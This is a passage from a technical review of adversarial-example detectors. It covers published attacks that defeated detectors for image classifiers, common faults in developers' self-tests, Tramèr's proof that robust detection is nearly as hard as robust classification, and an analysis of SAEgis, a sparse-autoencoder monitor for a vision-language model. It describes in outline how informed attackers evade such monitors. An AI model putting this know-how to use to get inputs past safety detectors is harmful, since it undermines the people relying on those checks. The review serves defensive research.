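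The experiment by Hosseini and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that no statistics of these scores can reveal an attack. Their repaired detector was a small network that received only 20 numbers per image and was trained on 1,000 attacks per round. The hardened detector of Metzen and colleagues, which took a whole inner layer as input, held up better after similar retraining, though against a weaker attack. Retraining may work better with richer features, but testing a retrained detector on old attacks is misleading, as the 83.1% shows.

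### Switching between the two goals

An attacker who cannot match a clean image's features must return to minimising the weighted sum L + λD. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this often makes a detector look strong. The attack can use up its pixel limit pushing the alarm score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, which they call perturbation waste. As with the dropout detector, there may also be no single λ that suits the whole attack.

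Their attack checks at every step whether the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. If it does not, the step reduces L, and if it does, the step reduces D. A refined version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. For a step on the classifier, the direction is

∇L − (∇L · ∇D / ‖∇D‖²) ∇D

This direction is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step along it leaves the alarm score almost unchanged.

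Bryniarski and colleagues used the attack on four published detectors. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector when no pixel could change by more than 1% of its range. The new attacks had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, with the detector's false positive rate at 5%.

| Detector | What it examines | Success in the developers' tests | Success of the new attack |
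|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity of activations to those of planted decoy patterns | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations in the network's dense layers | 13% at most | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | 9% at most | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

Dense Layer Analysis most resembles today's feature monitors because it trains a second network to separate the activations of clean and attacked images. With a limit of 8/255, the attack always succeeded against it. Even if the defender had accepted false alarms on half of all clean images, 86.5% of these attacks would have worked. The developers of this detector and of the honeypot confirmed that the altered images evaded detection. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced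 that detector's final stage with their own neural network.

### Visual words and other interpretable features

In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) built a classifier whose internal features are pictures, whereas the detectors described so far use quantities that mean little to a person. "BoW" stands for bag of words, and the "words" are typical appearances of each kind of object.

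The classifier compares the vector v at each position of its last convolutional layer with a list of stored vectors b_1 to b_K, called codewords. The weight of codeword k at that position is

a_k(v) = exp(−α‖v − b_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−α‖v − b_j‖²)

A codeword close to v gets nearly all the weight. The network averages these weights over all positions and bases its label on the averages. Each codeword comes from a picture that a generator network produced to represent one variety of one class, so a person can look up which picture the network matched most closely to any input. This network lost little accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 87.95% against 87.54%.

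If an attack makes the network label a frog as a truck, the most active codeword will usually have a picture of a truck. The detector is another network that compares the input with this picture and flags the input if the two seem to show different things. It works well against attackers who don't know about it. On CIFAR-10, it rated a Carlini-Wagner attack as more suspicious than a harmless image about 96% of the time.

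In their first test with an informed attacker, Nakka and Salzmann added a term to the attack that kept the altered image's codeword weights close to those of the original. Compared with its results against the uninformed attack, the detector did slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, no worse on photographs of house numbers, and slightly better on CIFAR-10. An informed attack should do clearly better than an uninformed one, and Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning that the attack does not fit the defence when it doesn't. That seems likely here, because the detector compares the image with the codeword's picture, whereas the added term compared the image with its original.

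In the second test, the attacker had access to every network. The attacker first fooled the classifier, then altered the image again so that its features inside the detector matched those of the active codeword's picture. This is another form of representation matching, and the interpretable codeword supplied the target. The attack succeeded every time on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A single-step fast gradient attack succeeded 0% and 2.8% of the time, respectively, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

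Adversarial training of the detector then reduced the success of the stronger attack to 8.0% on MNIST and 27.2% on Fashion-MNIST. This is an improvement, but Nakka and Salzmann report it only for these two simple datasets and give no false positive rate for the retrained detector. The attack's second step also had no term to keep the image misclassified, so a better attack might succeed more often.

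The set of networks with one detector per label gives stronger evidence for adversarial training, because outsiders attacked it. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attack, but with false positives at 5%, the attack reduced accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one more point, so some robustness seems real. However, adversarial training of an ordinary classifier achieves more than 37% without any detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector on attacks that already target it and the classifier together, including the attack of Bryniarski and colleagues.

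Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a 2018 interpretable detector for face recognition, did worse. As *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes it, AmI strengthens the neurons associated with recognisable features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags the image if the prediction changes. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced its recall to 0% with attacks that ignored the detector and aimed for any wrong identity. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that other settings still catch Carlini's attacks. It also points out that Carlini counted only missed attacks. But because Carlini's attacks ignored the detector, catching them is weak evidence that AmI would catch an attack tuned to the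 new settings.

### The transport detector

The best result that developers report for a detector of this kind comes from Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. It applies to residual networks, in which every block adds an update to its input:

x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m)

An image thus follows a path through the network, with r_m as the step at block m. An altered image starts near clean images of its true class and must at some point join the path of another class, so some of its steps should be unusual. For each block, the detector records the average squared size of the step and the cosine of the angle between the step and a fixed vector. This gives 32 numbers for one of the networks in the study. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the image as clean or attacked.

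Karkar and colleagues also trained the image classifier with a penalty on the squared sizes of the steps. The penalty makes clean images follow shorter and more similar paths, so unusual paths stand out.

Karkar and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. In the first, the attacker knew the network but learned only whether the detector raised an alarm. Starting from 1,700 images that fooled the network but not the detector, the attacker got 16.5% to fool both on the ordinary network and 6.8% on the network with the penalty. In the second attack, the attacker also knew which features the detector used, and 14% of images fooled both on the network with the penalty. Since the detector had caught almost every successful attack beforehand, Karkar and colleagues concluded that recall falls to 85% at worst. This figure fits the network with the penalty, but on the ordinary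 network the first attack alone lowers recall to slightly below 84%.

The second attack was probably not close to the best possible. A random forest has no useful gradient, because a small change in its input usually leaves every tree's vote the same. The attacker therefore searched first for a list of feature values z that the forest accepted, and then for an image that produced them:

minimise −L(x′, y) + c₁‖T(x′) − z‖ + c₂‖x′ − x‖

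T(x′) is the list of features for the altered image, and L is the network's loss on the true label y. The search for z did not involve images, so perhaps no image near x can produce those values. A more natural target would be the features of a clean image from the wrong class, since at least one real image produces them, but Karkar and colleagues do not report trying this. They acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests, or a different loss, would probably be stronger.

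Some points favour the detector. Its best version combines two forests, and the adaptive attacks targeted only one. It also reads every block, so an attacker would have to imitate a clean image's whole path through the encoder. Matching the clean image at one late layer would leave the earlier steps unusual.

The detection rate can also fall below 85% when attackers don't adapt to the detector. When Karkar and colleagues trained the detector only on fast gradient attacks, it caught 72.9% of successful Carlini-Wagner attacks on a network for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. No independent group appears to have published a retest, so the 85% comes from two attacks that the developers designed, and a better attack could only lower it.

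### How self-tests go wrong

Many developers stopped their attacks too early. One of the thirteen defences, which combined several classifiers, had a published accuracy of 48% against a ten-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack from different starting points reduced it to 7%, and adding a different type of attack reduced it to zero.

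The attacks in other tests optimized the wrong quantity, often by targeting one component and ignoring the rest. Gong and colleagues' "second-round" attack in 2017 had this fault, as did the search for z against the transport detector, to a lesser degree. In the defence with one detector per label, an image has to satisfy only the detector for the label the classifier chose. The developers' attack raised the highest score among all the wrong labels' detectors, even if that detector was not the one checking the image. Bryniarski and colleagues also attack one component at a time, but they check the classifier before every step and return to it whenever its label changes back.

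Misleading gradients are harder to notice. The two-check detector's developers tested it with an attack that combined four losses, which is difficult to optimise, and their code left out a standard step that fixes the size of each move. The gradient shrank by a factor of 100,000 or more when the classifier was confident, so the attack barely moved. The gradient had also shrunk this way in the first attack on the dropout detector. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because attacks using two common losses succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, when the two normally differ by a few points. Instead of using the four losses, they made an altered image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to zero with no detections.

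Another of the thirteen defences applied TopK, the selection step of many sparse autoencoders, in every layer of the classifier. Changing the image by less than 0.1% could switch activations on or off and make the loss jump, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss at nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image, and accuracy under attack fell from the published 13.1% to zero, and from 50% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. A plain gradient attack on a detector built from a sparse autoencoder that uses TopK could fail solely because of these jumps in the loss.

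One way to expose these faults is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. The attack should then always succeed eventually, if only by replacing the input entirely. In the original tests of the speech detector, an unlimited attack sometimes failed, which indicated a fault in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, which always succeeded and raised the typical distortion only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

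A standard set of attacks would not be enough to evaluate detectors. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, cannot be applied directly to detectors, and it only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They also argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Testing a detector against an attack designed for an earlier detector is therefore little more than a basic check.

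## A proof that detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that withstands image changes of size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 and never rejects an image. The classifier is far too slow to run, but it needs no extra training data. The proof covers every detector of small changes to images, whereas breaking one detector does not show that the next will fail. Robust classifiers have improved slowly despite years of research, so if a detector's published figures imply a classifier much better than existing ones, the detector's developers probably did not attack it hard enough.

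The proof uses only the detector's outputs, so it applies whether the detector reads pixels, a hidden layer or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### What counts as an error

In the theorem, a detector f is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, for rejecting the image. Let x be a clean image with correct label y, and let d measure the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any colour value. The detector's clean error is the share of clean images for which f(x) ≠ y, so rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

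The detector's robust error at distance ε is the share of clean images for which

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The detector may reject an altered image or label it correctly, but must not accept it with a wrong label. Without the condition on clean images, a detector that rejected everything would have no errors. A classifier g cannot reject, so its robust error is the share of clean images for which some x̂ within the distance gets a wrong label.

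The theorem is that if f has clean error α and robust error β at distance ε, there is a classifier g with clean error at most α and robust error at most β at distance ε/2.

### The proof

Given an input x̂, which may or may not be altered, g works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives that image.
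3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. The detector must accept x, since rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

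The search may find a different image x′ before it finds x. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x. The only label the detector gives to accepted images that close to x is y, so g returns y. This means g can fail only on images where f already failed, and its robust error is at most β. On clean images, g repeats every label that f gives and can only gain on those that f rejects, so its clean error is at most α.

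For example, suppose ε is 8/255 and a pixel's red value is 120. The attacker may raise it to 124. The search then covers values from 120 to 128, a range that includes the original value and stays within 8 steps of it.

Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can correct only one flipped bit but can detect two, because turning 000 into 111 takes three flips.

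### Ordinary detection rates imply unusual classifiers

Suppose developers test a detector on 1,000 photographs against changes of up to ε = 8/255. It mislabels 50 clean photographs and wrongly rejects another 20. An attacker can alter 50 more so that the detector accepts them under a wrong label. The detector fails on 120 photographs, so its robust accuracy is 88%. The theorem then gives a classifier that correctly labels the other 880 under any change of up to 4/255.

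Among CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without outside data, the best that Tramèr could cite reached a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The detector's false positive rate of 2% and recall of about 95% would imply a classifier nine percentage points better, a large advance in a field where progress is slow.

One could object that nobody can run g. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 4/255 allows each up to nine settings, so the number of images to search has nearly 3,000 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the images that the detector accepts. Robust classifiers may also be easy to build with unlimited computation, in which case it would be no surprise that a detector implies one.

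Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. Adversarially trained networks can also label all the attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly and still fail on new ones. g uses the detector exactly as its developers trained it, so g gets no new data. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help.

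### From classifier to detector

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker could move x by up to ε to an image x̂ that this detector accepts under a wrong label. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so no such x̂ exists.

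Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the midpoint does not always exist. For example, if distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel. The converse does hold for Euclidean distance and for the largest change to any pixel value.

Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the theorem and its converse. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, the figures were 33% and 32%. With these methods, being able to reject images roughly doubled the size of change that a system could withstand at a given accuracy.

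### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. Where the developers had not reported robust error, Tramèr estimated it by adding the share of attacks missed, the false positive rate and the error on clean images. This sum may count the same image twice, so the developers' claims could be even stronger than the estimate implies.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best one available for comparison. The table shows some of the results, including those for Raghuram and colleagues (2021), Miller and colleagues (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), Lee and colleagues (2018), and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017).

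| Dataset | Detector | Detector's limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Accuracy of the comparison classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues | 8.9 (Euclidean) | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
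| CIFAR-10 | Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The MNIST result of Raghuram and colleagues is implausible even without the theorem. They reported that their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks that changed an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9. On average, an MNIST image is closer than that to a real image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore substitute that real image, and no detector could catch this without also rejecting clean images.

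Most of the other developers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance, though some of the developers may not have meant them that way.

The discrepancy also varies in size, with Miller and colleagues' result exceeding the comparison by 45 points and Feinman and colleagues' by only 7. A detector can pass the check without being robust. The odds detector of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann passed, even though informed attackers had already reduced its recall to zero.

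### Robust classifiers today

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made this comparison. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if researchers have found one. The best CIFAR-10 entries from 2021 correctly classified about 66% of attacked images at 8/255. In April 2026 the leader was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained with 300 million artificial images. It scores 73.71% on attacked images and 93.68% on clean ones. RobustBench's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

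Small gains among the top entries are hard to verify. One CIFAR-10 entry, which makes the network's internal features sparser, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that defense. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports further gains from adding a distance-based classifier to existing robust networks. The design interferes with gradients, so Wang had to develop a special attack to test it.

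On CIFAR-10, both detectors still imply classifiers more robust than any on the list. Lee and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the top classifier on the list reaches 73.71% at the easier limit of 8/255. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% accuracy at 2/255, which no classifier on the list reaches even on clean images.

On ImageNet, the gap has partly closed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a classifier that reaches 71.0% at 4/255. This beats the 68% at 1/255 that Ma and Liu's detector implies, but not the 76% at 5/255 that Hendrycks and Gimpel's implies. Training it also took over a billion images, about a thousand times as many as in the standard ImageNet training set, whereas the theorem's classifier needs no more data than the detector.

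More computation alone is unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will level off near 90%, about the accuracy people achieve on the attacked images. They estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

The leader's score can also be used to judge new detectors. If a CIFAR-10 detector's rates of false positives, missed attacks and clean mistakes at 16/255 add up to less than 26%, the detector implies a classifier that would beat the record at 8/255. With 2% false positives and 5% clean mistakes, any recall above about 81% against the best possible attack would imply such a classifier.

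Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On clean images, the robust classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

A detector built from a robust classifier can also reject clean images. The converse construction, applied to the CIFAR-10 leader, would reject at least 19.97% of them. That is the share of images that the leader labels correctly until an attacker alters them (93.68% minus 73.71%).

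### Where the theorem applies

Robust detection may still be possible under the theorem. People easily recognise most slightly altered images, so robust classifiers presumably can exist, and by the converse so can robust detectors. The converse also gives the detector the classifier's robust accuracy at twice the distance. Tramèr's comparison classifier for CIFAR-10 was right on 59% of images at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. The converse turns it into a detector with 59% robust accuracy at 20/255, where the classifier alone would score at most 44%.

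The proof depends on a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. A patch in one corner followed by a patch in the opposite corner produces a change that no single patch of either size could make. If the patch's position is fixed and each value can change only by a limited amount, the largest change to any value is a proper distance, and the theorem applies.

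Readable text is even harder to cover, because black letters on a white page change some pixel values by the full 255 steps. If the limit allowed changes that large at every pixel, an attacker could replace the whole picture, and no classifier can withstand that.

The theorem also assumes that every image within ε of x still has the label y. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by showing three team members and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some clearly showed a different one. A system that correctly reports what such an image now shows is still marked wrong. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

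An agent's output is more open-ended than a label, since several actions may be reasonable on the same page. The main proof still works if the clean image determines a set of acceptable answers, because g only needs every answer the detector accepts near x to be in that set. The converse fails because the detector would reject neighbouring images whose answers differ, even when both answers are acceptable.

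Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found a similar asymmetry in a different setting, where the attacker and defender both have limited computation. They proved that in classification, a defender can detect malicious inputs if and only if it can answer them correctly. They also used cryptographic tools to construct a task with many correct answers, where a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attack.

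*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of their paper, bears on Tramèr's doubt that extra computation would help. In its artificial task, each question contains a partly completed long calculation, and a correct answer must carry it further. The attacker feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions, encrypted to hide how far the calculation has gone. Any fixed model eventually fails, but a defender who continues the calculation after receiving each question does not. Computation at the time of answering can therefore provide robustness that no fixed model has. It is doubtful that it does so for images, since Gluch and colleagues also cite tests in which practical defences of this kind needed more computation and were no more robust than fixed ones.

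Tramèr's robust error also counts an image as a failure if a successful alteration exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Real attackers have limited time and often lack the detector's parameters. Gluch and colleagues describe earlier work that used digital signatures to build classifiers that no attacker with realistic computing power can fool, although one with unlimited power could. Feature-level detectors lack this kind of protection, and in 2017 attacks built on a substitute detector often transferred to the real one.

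## A sparse autoencoder used as a detector inside a vision-language model

Most detectors that researchers have broken were built to protect image classifiers with a short list of labels. SAEgis, which appeared in May 2026, monitors a vision-language model and so comes closer to what an agent would need. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to perturbation attacks, then counts how often a new image activates them. It was tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model.

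### From activations to an alarm

The full version of SAEgis monitors the first and eleventh layers of the vision encoder and the projection network that passes the image to the language model.

At each place, SAEgis lists the 256 features whose average scores rise most from clean images to attacked ones. An image's count is the average number of listed features active per position. SAEgis flags the image if its count exceeds a threshold, set so that 2% of a separate group of clean images exceed it. The three-layer version averages over the layers to reach a single decision.

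To use invented numbers, suppose feature A has an average score of 6.0 on attacked images and 1.5 on clean ones, while feature B, which responds to fur, has averages of 9.1 and 9.0. A is more likely to be on the list because its two averages differ more, even though B's averages are higher.

The projection layer has 1,024 positions for an 896-by-896 screenshot, and each position has 64 active features out of 32,768. If these were selected at random, about 64 × 256 / 32,768 = 0.5 of them would be on the 256-feature list. Suppose clean images do have counts near 0.5, and only 2% exceed 0.8. A new image in which listed features appear 1,229 times has a count of 1,229 / 1,024 = 1.2, so SAEgis flags it. An attacker would not have to remove the listed features altogether, because reducing their appearances to 800 would lower the count to 0.78 and the image would pass.

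### Results on known attacks

The developers used photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks (NIPS17), images from the LLaVA dataset, and medical images. They altered them with SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, three methods that rely on transfer from public models. Each test had 100 clean and 100 altered images.

The main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

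F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares SAEgis with two alternatives. The "two averages" detector is the distance-based version without an autoencoder. PIP, an older method, examines the model's attention patterns as it processes an irrelevant question about the image. "Across datasets" means the developers prepared the detector on one dataset and tested it on another. All figures are percentages.

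| Detector | F1 within a dataset | Precision across datasets | Recall across datasets | F1 across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 |
| SAEgis, projection only | 93.7 | 93.3 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Two averages, three layers | 98.0 | 71.4 | 99.9 | 82.2 |
| Two averages, projection only | 93.0 | 67.8 | 92.5 | 75.1 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 96.8 | 70.4 | 79.4 |

The autoencoder does no better than the two averages within a dataset. It helps on unfamiliar images, where the simpler detector catches almost every attack but also flags many harmless pictures.

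F1 doesn't show how many false alarms SAEgis raises, but the number can be calculated from precision and recall because each test had 100 clean images. When prepared and tested on the same dataset, the three-layer version flagged about 2.2% of clean images, close to the 2% target. When the datasets differed, the rate averaged nearly 8% and ranged from 1% to 22%. The highest rate came from a detector prepared on medical images and FOA-Attack, then tested on the NIPS17 photographs. At a rate of 8%, a task that takes 50 screenshots would have about a 98% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, compared with 64% at the intended 2%.

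The developers traced such failures to shifts in the number of listed features that images activated. In one case, clean medical images activated more of these features than the clean LLaVA images used to set the threshold, so a single-layer version flagged 41 of 100 of them. In another, the counts shifted downwards and attacked images fell below the threshold. An operator could correct both faults by setting a new threshold on local images, provided those images were clean. But an agent that browses the open web has no fixed kind of image to use for this.

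### Results on a new attack

SAEgis failed more seriously when the attack changed. When its features were selected using SSA-CWA images and it was tested on the other two attacks, recall at the projection layer was between 28% and 58%, down from between 79% and 95% when the same attack was used for selection and testing. In one of these cases, the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

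The next table gives the recall on M-Attack of detectors prepared on SSA-CWA.

| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, projection only | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, first encoder layer only | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Two averages, projection only | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Two averages, three layers | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Combining layers solved the problem in these tests, with or without an autoencoder. On the medical images, the first layer alone caught 83% of attacks, the projection alone caught 30%, and the two together caught 90%. A layer that rarely exceeds its own threshold can still give attacked images slightly higher counts than clean ones, and averaging uses that difference.

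These results are weaker evidence about new attacks than they seem. M-Attack and FOA-Attack have similar designs, and the developers found that they activate almost the same features, so they amount to little more than one new attack. The reported tests also cover only transfer from SSA-CWA to the other two.

More importantly, all three attacks are made with zero knowledge of the detector, in Carlini and Wagner's terms. None of the main experiments includes an attack aimed at SAEgis, and nobody appears to have published one since. The experiments also cover only perturbations, though other researchers have used autoencoders against typographic attacks.

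### Recognising attacks and detecting anomalies

SAEgis works more by recognising attacks similar to its developers' examples than by detecting anomalies in general. This explains both its advantage on unfamiliar images and its weakness against new attacks.

The detectors differ most clearly when they are prepared on medical images and tested on the LLaVA images. With M-Attack, the two-averages detector with three layers flagged about 95 of the 100 clean images, because almost any everyday picture is far from an average medical scan. SAEgis flagged 10 of them. Its list contains features that respond to attacks, so it can be largely unaffected by unfamiliar content.

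Reconstruction error would have been closer to true anomaly detection, since it requires no examples of attacks, but it barely distinguished attacked images from clean ones. An experiment by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggests why. They replaced the activations at one layer of a CLIP vision encoder with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They used images that the encoder classified correctly until an attack changed each colour value by up to 2% of its range. If the autoencoder could not represent the attack, the reconstruction should have removed it and restored the correct label. At three of the four layers they tested, accuracy on attacked images rose only from 0% to 1% or 2%. At the last layer it reached 11%, but the reconstruction also cut accuracy on clean images to 86%. The autoencoder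 had therefore reproduced most of what made the attack work, despite having been trained on ordinary images.

Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation of how an attack can work through ordinary features. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, then a reading of feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

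where h is the activation vector. The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small changes so that the interference adds up in one direction. No single feature has to look strange.

They tested this idea on small networks in which they controlled the overlap. The attacks found by gradient methods closely matched the theory's predictions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was weaker on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, the correlation between the predicted and observed patterns was 0.89 when they compressed the image into 2 numbers, but only 0.16 when they used 10. Interference may therefore explain only part of how attacks on ordinary networks succeed.

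### What the first layer may be detecting

The SAEgis paper suggests that the first encoder layer may transfer well to new attacks because it responds to fine textures and edges that different perturbations share. It reports that the three attacks share many features at that layer, but that SSA-CWA shares fewer with the other two at deeper layers.

Other work on CLIP supports this. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compared CLIP's features for an image before and after filtering out fine detail. The features of clean images and images with random noise stayed nearly the same even after heavy filtering, but those of attacked images changed abruptly. The attacks depended on medium and fine detail, where CLIP is also most sensitive to change.

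If fine detail is the main clue, a detector may not need the model's activations at all. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics directly from the pixels, including the distribution of fine and coarse detail and the directions of edges, and a small classifier uses them to label the image as clean or attacked. It was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the kind of attack in its training data and 86.17% to 99.6% on other kinds. These figures are not directly comparable with those for SAEgis, because the attacks and datasets differ. Still, a detector using only pixel statistics generalised from one standard attack to others, so such generalisation is weak evidence that a detector has found something fundamental about how attacks affect a model.

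An informed attacker could try to avoid unusual fine detail, but would then give up the changes to which the encoder is most sensitive. SAEgis also monitors the projection layer, so the attacker would have to produce the intended meaning there while keeping the first layer's count low. Monitoring both ends of the encoder is probably the design's best feature. Still, the attacker only has to lower the average count across three layers, so one layer's count can stay high if the others are low enough.

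### What its detection rates would imply

Tramèr's theorem shows that a robust detector can be converted into a classifier that is robust at half the distance, which helps in judging how likely these rates are to hold against the best possible attack. SAEgis does not assign labels, so suppose that an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses it to reject images. The ordinary networks that Bunzel matched with robust ImageNet classifiers of the same design had a median accuracy of 83.12%, or a clean error of 16.88%. On the NIPS17 photographs, the worst within-dataset result for three-layer SAEgis was one false alarm and no missed attacks. Adding the false positive rate (1%), the miss rate (0%) and the clean error (16.88%) gives a total error of 17.88%, or a robust accuracy of about 82%.

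If these rates held against every change of up to 8/255, the theorem would give a classifier with 82% robust accuracy at 4/255. The robust ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's collection reach between 26% and 64% at that distance, and the one trained on over a billion images reaches 71.0%. SAEgis would therefore imply a classifier that beats the record by 11 percentage points without adversarial training. If the rates also held for larger changes, the implied classifier would be even more robust.

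Small samples do not explain the gap. With 100 images of each kind, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3% and the false positive rate nearly 5%, but even those rates would imply an accuracy of about 75%.

But the result depends heavily on false alarms. In the worst test across datasets, SAEgis caught all 100 attacks but flagged 22 clean photographs. The same calculation then gives only 61%, which existing classifiers exceed. If SAEgis rejected a fifth of all harmless images, it could be robust without implying a breakthrough, but it would be of little use to an agent.

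The calculation suggests that a strong informed attack would either reduce recall substantially or force the operator to accept many more false alarms. This does not contradict the developers' results, because they never claim that their rates hold against the best possible attack.

### Whether sparse features stay stable

How hard such an attack would be depends on how easily someone can change which sparse features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this in language models. Their attacker could replace one token in a short text or add one at the end. They measured the effect by comparing the k most active features before and after the change:

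overlap = (number of features in both lists) / k

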